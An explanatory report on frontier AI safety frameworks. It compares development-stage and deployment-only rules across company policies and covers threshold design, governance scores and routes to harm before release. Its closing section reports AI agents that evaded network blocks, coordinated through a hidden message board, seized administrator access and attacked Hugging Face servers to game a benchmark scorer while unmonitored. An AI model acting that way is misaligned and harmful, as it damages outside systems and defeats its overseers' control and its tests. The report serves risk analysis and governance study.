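# Assessing the risk of frontier AI models before they are built: development-stage and deployment-only safety frameworks

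## Safety frameworks and the stages of a model's life

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. Many of the companies that build such models publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules stating which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These abilities could lead to large-scale harm, such as expert help with biological weapons or skill at breaking into computer networks. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

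Safety frameworks differ in when their conditions start to apply. A *deployment-only framework* sets conditions only for releasing a model to outside users. A *development-stage framework* also sets conditions for starting training, continuing it, or using the model inside the company. The distinction matters because a model exists for weeks or months before its release, and in that time people can steal or misuse it, or it can act harmfully on its own.

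### From plan to release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages that often overlap: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a usable system, deployment, and later updates. Following one model through these stages shows how the risks and the options change.

During planning there is no new model to steal. The company has data, training code, and older or smaller models whose test scores give some idea of how the new one will turn out. It can still easily change nearly everything, including the model's size and whether to train it at all. Staff can also remove dangerous material from the data. If they think of this only after pre-training, they may have to repeat that stage, which is the most expensive one.

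In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a "base model", stored as a file of weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The company saves copies of this file, called checkpoints, during training. The engineers running the job can reach these files, and so can an intruder who gets past the company's security. Staff can stop the run at any moment, but the weights already saved still exist. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing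 access, but trained weights remain worth stealing even if nobody trains them further.

The next stage is post-training. A major part of it is now the reinforcement learning (RL) run, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model can therefore gain dangerous skills in the same weeks that it learns to behave well. Changing the tasks or rewards costs much less than a new pre-training run, but the good behavior is also cheap to remove. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, assumed that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training it.

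Internal deployment gives the company's own researchers and engineers access to the model, often before anyone outside has heard of it. Some of them use it to help build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly taking part in building their next version. At this stage the company can easily change the conditions of use, such as who has access, which tools the model can use, and what gets logged.

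At release, the company extends access to customers, usually through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights itself. It can still add filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. Updates follow in either case, usually through further training of the existing model.

### How a threshold rule works

A framework is built around a conditional rule. The *Issue Brief* on these frameworks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, sets out the steps. The company identifies a threat and works out how a model could contribute to it. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the model would pose an unacceptable risk without stronger safeguards, and specifies how and when it will test for that level. If a model reaches the threshold,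 the company applies the safeguards, or restricts further development and release until it has them. Governance rules specify who checks that the company follows these steps.

Capability thresholds serve as a proxy for risk because nobody can measure the probability that a given model will contribute to a disaster, but staff can measure whether it completes a particular task. How useful a threshold is depends on how well that task indicates the risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends defining thresholds by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. It also says that no fixed set of tests is likely to catch every risk reliably, so it allows for expert forecasts and unexpected findings from exploratory work.

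A model improves between tests, so a company that tests only for the dangerous level may discover that its model passed it some time ago. To leave a buffer, staff can test for a lower warning level, which triggers the response when the model reaches it. In a 2023 document, Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and aimed to set the warning level a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous one. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test, and effective compute grows fourfold before the next one. It can then grow by a further factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the model reaches the dangerous level, which allows training to continue while staff run the tests. This calculation assumes that staff can tell how far the warning level is from the dangerous one,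 but Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of framework treat the same model. Suppose a company fears that its next model could attack electricity grids. It sets the threshold at the ability to break into a typical grid operator's control network without expert help. Its staff build twenty mock networks to test for this ability. A model that breaks into ten of them has reached the threshold, and one that breaks into five has reached the warning level. The company's current model breaks into two.

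| Stage | Deployment-only framework | Development-stage framework |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No condition | Staff forecast the new model's score. If they expect five or more, security against theft of the weights must be ready before training starts |
| Pre-training | No condition | Staff test checkpoints at set intervals. At five or more, training stops unless the security is working |
| RL run | No condition | The same tests and the same rule, with extra training of the checkpoint to bring out hidden skill |
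| Internal deployment | No condition | A full test comes before general staff access. At ten or more, only named staff may use the model, and monitors watch what it does |
| Release | A full test. At ten or more, no release until refusal training, misuse detection and customer checks work | The same |
| Updates | A new test if the company treats the update as a new release | A new test after a set amount of further training, or when the model gains new tools |

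Suppose a model can enter one of the twenty networks at the end of pre-training, seven halfway through the RL run and twelve at the end. Under the deployment-only framework, the company learns of the final score shortly before release, builds its safeguards, and launches a product that may be quite safe for its customers. Until then, the framework allows the company to keep the model behind whatever security it happens to have and let staff use it freely. Under the development-stage framework, the company must stop the run at seven unless the security is ready. This stricter framework mostly requires earlier preparation, and it delays development only if the preparation is late.

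METR regards testing before release as necessary but asks for earlier testing as well, because theft, misuse by insiders and misbehaviour by the model itself can happen before launch. There is still a reasonable case for testing only at release. METR points out that makers of cars, toys and medical devices test before sale because the main risk falls on the buyer, and that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from customers. Early tests also cost money and can mislead, since a half-trained model may fail at things the finished one will do easily.

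### Where the frameworks came from

Safety frameworks emerged in the autumn of 2023, and the early versions already covered the period before release. Anthropic's policy, published on 19 September, separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one, and set conditions on training to address the latter. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The paper's main illustration divides the safeguards much as the grid example does. If a model could increase the risk from biological weapons, the developer needs strong information security before building it, and monitoring and restrictions on use before deploying it. METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

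The UK government published its list of emerging practices on 27 October, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The practices, which were optional, included assessing risk before development as well as before deployment, and preparing to pause a training run if a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. Developers would test predecessor models before training, checkpoints during training, and the finished model before deployment, then retest it regularly afterwards. On 18 December, OpenAI published a framework that scored each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI allowed deployment up to "medium" and further development up to "high", so even this early framework mixed the two types.

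Governments then asked companies to address risk throughout a model's life cycle. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

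The commitments are voluntary, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide how much early assessment it must do. Still, Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve such frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers use would score 54%, three times the median. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) tries to make the Seoul phrase more specific. Its list of things to disclose includes the location and size of the computing cluster, the security measures, and how many weeks evaluators will have.

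### When does a model begin?

"Before training" used to refer to a fairly definite point in time, because a new model meant a new pre-training run, large enough for outsiders to notice. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that lawmakers had based their rules on that assumption just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models. Caputo's suggestion that pre-training might be reaching its limits has not held up, and Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power for it still brings gains. The concern about the rules still applies, because so much improvement now comes after pre-training.

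A company can also build several products on one base model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while their scores on a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. Equal loss suggests that the models shared a base but does not prove it. If they did, "before the model is built" could mean before the RL run that produced the difference in capability, or before the base model's pre-training, perhaps a year earlier.

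Anthropic's actions in late 2026 show why it matters which stage of a model's life a safety measure applies to. The company postponed pre-training of its next model until January 2027, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay did not extend to all of its research and development. Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

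An early online essay, *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, made the underlying point before most of these events. It argued that "training" and "deployment" each imply several properties that don't always occur together. People expect that during training the weights change, mistakes are harmless, the model is cut off from the world, and the range of situations it encounters is more or less fixed. They expect the reverse in deployment. But a company may keep adjusting the weights after release, or let a model browse the web during training, as OpenAI did with WebGPT, which learned to answer questions by searching online. The essay predicted that such exceptions would become more common, since a model can be useful long before its training ends and its makers will want to use it. It recommended replacing the two labels, where possible, with the name of the property that matters.

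One reader objected that safety requires sharper boundaries, with a separate testing phase between training and deployment and well-isolated environments for both training and testing. The essay's author largely agreed with the aim but doubted that anyone could securely isolate a very powerful system, or that companies would give up the benefits of training on the live web. Internal deployment blurs the boundary between training and deployment, because the model does real work with real consequences while it may still be in training.

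A framework can handle an unclear starting point by tying its tests to events that staff can observe, such as a set increase in computation, the first internal use, or a new tool. Anthropic's 2023 policy had two such triggers, the fourfold increase in effective compute and a three-month timer meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of how it might track effective compute, but Kaplan stresses that pre-training loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. If a company relied on pre-training loss, its measure would not change during an RL run like the one that separates o1 from GPT-4o, and only the three-month timer would prompt a test.

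## What the labs' published frameworks require before release

Few published frameworks are strictly deployment-only. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Nine include conditions for halting a planned release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Six companies have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver have conditions only for release. Magic, which builds coding models, and NVIDIA have them only for development. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has neither.

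Amazon, xAI and Naver therefore come closest to the deployment-only type. But Amazon and xAI also promise to protect model weights from theft, and that promise can apply to a model still in training. By METR's count, Naver is the only one of the twelve that makes no such promise.

The table covers the frameworks of seven of these companies, in the versions METR compared. Its second column lists dangers that could arise even if nobody outside the company used the model.

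| Company and text | Internal dangers covered | Condition for halting release | Condition for halting development | States when it tests | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (since replaced) | Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | A threshold shows "when we need to upgrade our protections" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | "halt further development" |
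| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Without mitigation, models "may pose heightened risk" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | "we will stop development" |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test results serve for "informing decisions" |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Automated AI research | Yes | No | Yes | "will apply appropriate safeguards" |
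| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Loss of control | Yes | No | No | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

A condition for halting development helps only with the dangers a framework covers. Amazon lists automated AI research as a danger but has no condition for halting development if a model gains that ability. Such a model could speed up the building of its successors inside Amazon, even without being released.

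Meta has a firm rule but applies it to fewer dangers. The company wrote that if a model reaches its "critical" threshold "and cannot be mitigated, we will stop development". The threshold covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so a model that could escape its developers' control would not trigger the rule. The rule also leaves room for judgment, because Meta's own staff assess whether mitigation is possible and a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model that only matched a tool available elsewhere might not count.

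Microsoft's condition is broader, since the company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can adapt to different models while the science is still developing, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell when the promise requires a pause.

### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to 2026

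OpenAI set out its first rules in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced them with version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
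| What leads to a test | Any notable change in ability, before, during or after training | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold; a checkpoint if forecasts justify it | A planned deployment; lighter tests when a model's risk may have changed |
| What OpenAI needs to continue training | Risk no higher than "high" once safeguards are in place | At High, security controls. At Critical, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
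| Internal deployment | No separate rule, though "high" risk might mean limiting access to named staff | At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use | Some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The same | Refers to the 2025 arrangement; the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees risk for EU purposes |
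| Typical wording | "can be developed further" | "halt further development" | "may be approved for continued development" |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would score each model twice in every category of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. An online commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate limits. The higher limit for development makes sense only if few people can access the model, so OpenAI also had to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights by the time a model reached "high" without safeguards.

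OpenAI illustrated the limit on development with a hypothetical case. Staff find a better way to prompt a model, and they now forecast that the next model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months, when its training ends. The company stops training until safeguards bring the risk down to "high", and has an outside auditor check the result if it can find a qualified one. Work that makes the model safer may continue during the pause. OpenAI described pausing development or deployment as a last resort that might be necessary.

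Under these rules, OpenAI planned to measure safeguards by running the same tests on the protected model and treating a lower score as lower risk. A low score can be misleading, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack will score badly on a test of cyberattacks even though someone who steals the weights can easily remove the refusals. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

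The 2025 version also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing such risks.

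The changes were mixed for models in training. Security controls at High now explicitly apply during development, and the rule for internal use was new. OpenAI justified that rule by saying that a model able to bypass sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's efforts to track every other risk. But OpenAI dropped its promise to test before, during and after training, along with a trigger based on growth in computing power. It now selects a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts and threat models suggest severe danger before release. The company explained that advances in reasoning were producing better models with less training and more frequent releases, so it needed tests that staff could run quickly. That is a fair reason to automate tests, but it does not explain why their timing should depend on releases rather than training.

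OpenAI also changed which abilities can stop development. In 2023, a model counted as "critical" if it could get past existing security and copy itself out of the company's systems, or if it could survive and replicate on its own. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics, saying its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. If a model shows the ability, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category, so the ability does not directly halt development.

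OpenAI still tracks self-improvement as a danger, but its 2025 framework changed the test for Critical. In the 2023 version, the example of a critical ability was a model that finds and confirms a twofold gain in computing efficiency by itself. In the 2025 version, Critical means either a superhuman AI researcher or several months in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If OpenAI relied on the second criterion alone, it would halt development only after months of very fast progress.

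OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified which protections would be good enough for that level. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so writing down a standard would not be enough for training to resume. But the text contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives security controls and example safeguards for High models only. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, noted at the time that the responses to Critical thresholds were still unspecified.

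At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The 2023 text called for leadership to consult the board on those appointments, but the 2025 text does not.

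### What the Frontier Governance Framework covers

When OpenAI (2026) announced its newest framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two differ in scope. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

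The process covers fewer stages of a model's life, however. OpenAI applies it to covered models that it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" when the risk is that a model will get around oversight. This largely excludes models still in training and models that staff use internally without that risk. OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits early assessment but does not commit OpenAI to it.

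Tier 3, the highest level for cyberattacks, repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI left out the instruction to halt development that accompanies that definition in the 2025 text. OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. Of the three texts, the one that defines Tier 3 comes closest to a deployment-only framework.

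### The rewrite announced in August 2026

When OpenAI published the 2025 version of its framework, it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had not published the update by then. OpenAI said it was pausing only the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements.

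Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI argued that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve, and promised to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The basic scheme did largely date from then, but OpenAI had changed many of the details in 2025.

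The Hugging Face incident exposed the weakness of relying on a company's estimate of what its model can do, which a newer list of thresholds would not fix. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The 2025 framework also relies on the company's forecasts to decide on early testing. If OpenAI underestimates a model, it may therefore skip the test that would correct the estimate. In August the company began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model above a stated level of general ability. Someone must still judge whether a model is above that level, but the rule does not depend on a forecast that the particular model will be dangerous.

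OpenAI released Astra before the new text was published. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The release may have complied with the 2025 rules, which allow a Critical model to be released if its safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI had to decide what was sufficient without a published standard for that level.

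On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November, it described its safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Neither document replaces the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not appear to have updated as of early December 2026. It remains OpenAI's formal framework, although some of the company's stated practice now goes further.

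### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic started with a clearer promise than OpenAI and later weakened it. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to follow the required safety procedures, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic hoped that the prospect of a pause would push its staff to finish safeguards on time, and that other companies would adopt similar rules.

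Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, still included a pause, but only after other options. If the required safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic still had to stop training if a model in pre-training matched the capabilities of one that already needed stronger security than the company had. Anthropic described the changes as a more flexible approach based on its experience with the first version. METR's comparison uses the text of version 2.2, an update of version 2.

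In version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It separated the measures it would take regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry, and put many of the strongest safeguards in the second group. It would still delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it believed that it had a significant lead over its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was serious. It also promised to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

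Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

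The last argument depends on what the pause is meant to achieve. A company that pauses alone cannot prevent a rival from building an equally dangerous model, but it can prevent its own next model from being stolen or causing harm inside the company. A promise that depends on having a lead is also weakest when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. After the change, METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development looks more generous than a count made today would, because Anthropic's condition now depends partly on its competitors.

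Under a related exception, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

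### Scoring the commitments

METR's comparison shows whether a framework contains an element, but not how firmly the company commits to it. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how firm the commitments are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score, they published the passages it was based on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

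The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. For thresholds, for instance, the researchers looked for a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for the safeguards it triggers. They also wanted the company to explain why meeting that standard would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit, and to commit to pausing if it could not meet the standard. OpenAI's Critical rule, for example, would have the sign of danger and the pause but not the safeguard standard.

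Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined every company's best practices would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot there by copying their peers. The same framework would score only 39% in risk analysis, against a median of 17%, which suggests that all the companies find risk analysis hard.

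Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, since they test mainly for dangers they have already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done. This last gap matters particularly before release, when mainly the company's own staff are exposed to a model and a misbehaving model may be a greater concern than a malicious customer.

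The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pauses in development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In other dangerous industries, risk executives and internal auditors are supposed to object when commercial pressure threatens to override a safety rule. Without them, an AI company can have a firmly worded condition for halting development but nobody outside the chain of command to insist that it be followed.

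Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear explanation. The researchers accept that a company may have good reasons to revise a rule, but without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot tell an improvement from a retreat. OpenAI's 2025 text includes such a list, which covers the new categories and the end of regular safety drills but omits the removal of the trigger based on computing power.

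The scores are low partly because the frameworks are compared with practices in aviation and nuclear power, which developed over decades, often through learning from accidents. The first AI safety frameworks date from 2023. The researchers acknowledge this and that their scoring involves judgment. A company might reasonably avoid precise promises about abilities that nobody has yet seen, since a badly chosen threshold could stop harmless work or miss a real danger. That argument is weaker for governance than for thresholds, because a company can name the person who decides on a pause without knowing what its next model will be able to do.

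The study measured written commitments, and a company may act better or worse than it has committed to. In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, including during training, although its published framework did not specifically require this. Unless OpenAI adds that requirement, it can stop the monitoring without revising the framework.

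## Harm that can occur before release

A model can cause serious harm before a release check in four main ways. For each, the table gives the earliest stage at which it can happen and the safeguard the company needs by then.

| Route to harm | Earliest stage | Safeguard needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Pre-training, once a checkpoint has abilities worth stealing | Security that can stop the likely thieves |
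| Misuse by insiders | When staff can first give a capable checkpoint instructions, usually in post-training | Access for named staff only, and logs that someone else reviews |
| Faster building of a successor | The model's first use in research, which may come before its training ends | A test of its research ability, and a plan for the successor's safeguards |
| Harmful action by the model | The first training tasks that involve tools, usually in the RL run | Isolation from other systems, monitoring, and staff with the authority to stop the run |

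An intruder who gets into a company's network, perhaps through an employee or a supplier, can copy a saved checkpoint and run it on other hardware. The thief can then remove the model's refusals at little expense, and nothing the company later adds to its own product affects the copy. RAND, a US research institute, says stolen weights give an attacker direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Its report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five levels of security, for opponents ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company is unlikely to move up several of those levels in the weeks between a worrying test and a release, so it has to start improving its security before training.

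Two known cases are similar, though neither was a theft from a training run. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights leaked after Meta shared them with researchers. In April 2026, Fortune reported that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had been using the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks. They did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

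An employee with legitimate access could misuse a model before release by asking it for help with something harmful, perhaps using a version that has not yet been trained to refuse. If nobody else reads the logs, the misuse goes unnoticed. METR suggests that staff might misuse models for ideological or practical reasons, and adds that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. The evidence for this danger is thin, because METR gives no actual case and the nearest example is the contractor in the Mythos story.

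The danger from a successor builds up more slowly. Using the new model to write training code and run experiments speeds up researchers' work, so the next model could reach a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready. METR points out that a misaligned model could also sabotage the research it is helping with. The successor would eventually be subject to a release check, but before then it could be stolen or misused in the same ways, and the company would have had less time to prepare. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones applies at the right stage, but it is useful only if staff can learn something important in that time.

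A model can also cause harm when nobody involved means to. For example, staff may give it tools and a task that turns out to be very hard or impossible. The model then tries methods that its developers did not intend, and a weakness in the test environment lets it reach other systems. If training rewards the result, the model becomes more likely to do this again. OpenAI's models went through all of these steps between May and July 2026.

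### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs for deployment. It ran the models without some of the protections in customers' versions so that it could see their full abilities. Most of the harmful activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with tools). GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

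The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that tried to get around the block on internet access on 8 May because it could not open the files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. On 12 May, another agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing protein database file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. In some cases, training rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

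OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff then blocked the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

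By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some refused and wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical, but over 90% of the agents using the board at the height of the attack took part.

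Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and an account on another service as staging posts. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In a separate test run, agents powered by a different unreleased model had regained control of the shared server with keys that earlier agents had left there.

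The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating on the test look legitimate. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes within hours of starting the message board. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. A capability threshold can show that a model is able to break into a network, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will try when it gets stuck on a test.

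OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company had focused it on internal deployment and major RL runs, which it considered the riskiest uses, and, as Constantin reports, had underestimated the prototype. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the company was testing the monitors on an incident it already understood. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the run continued even though responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and move through the network.

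Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI system on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

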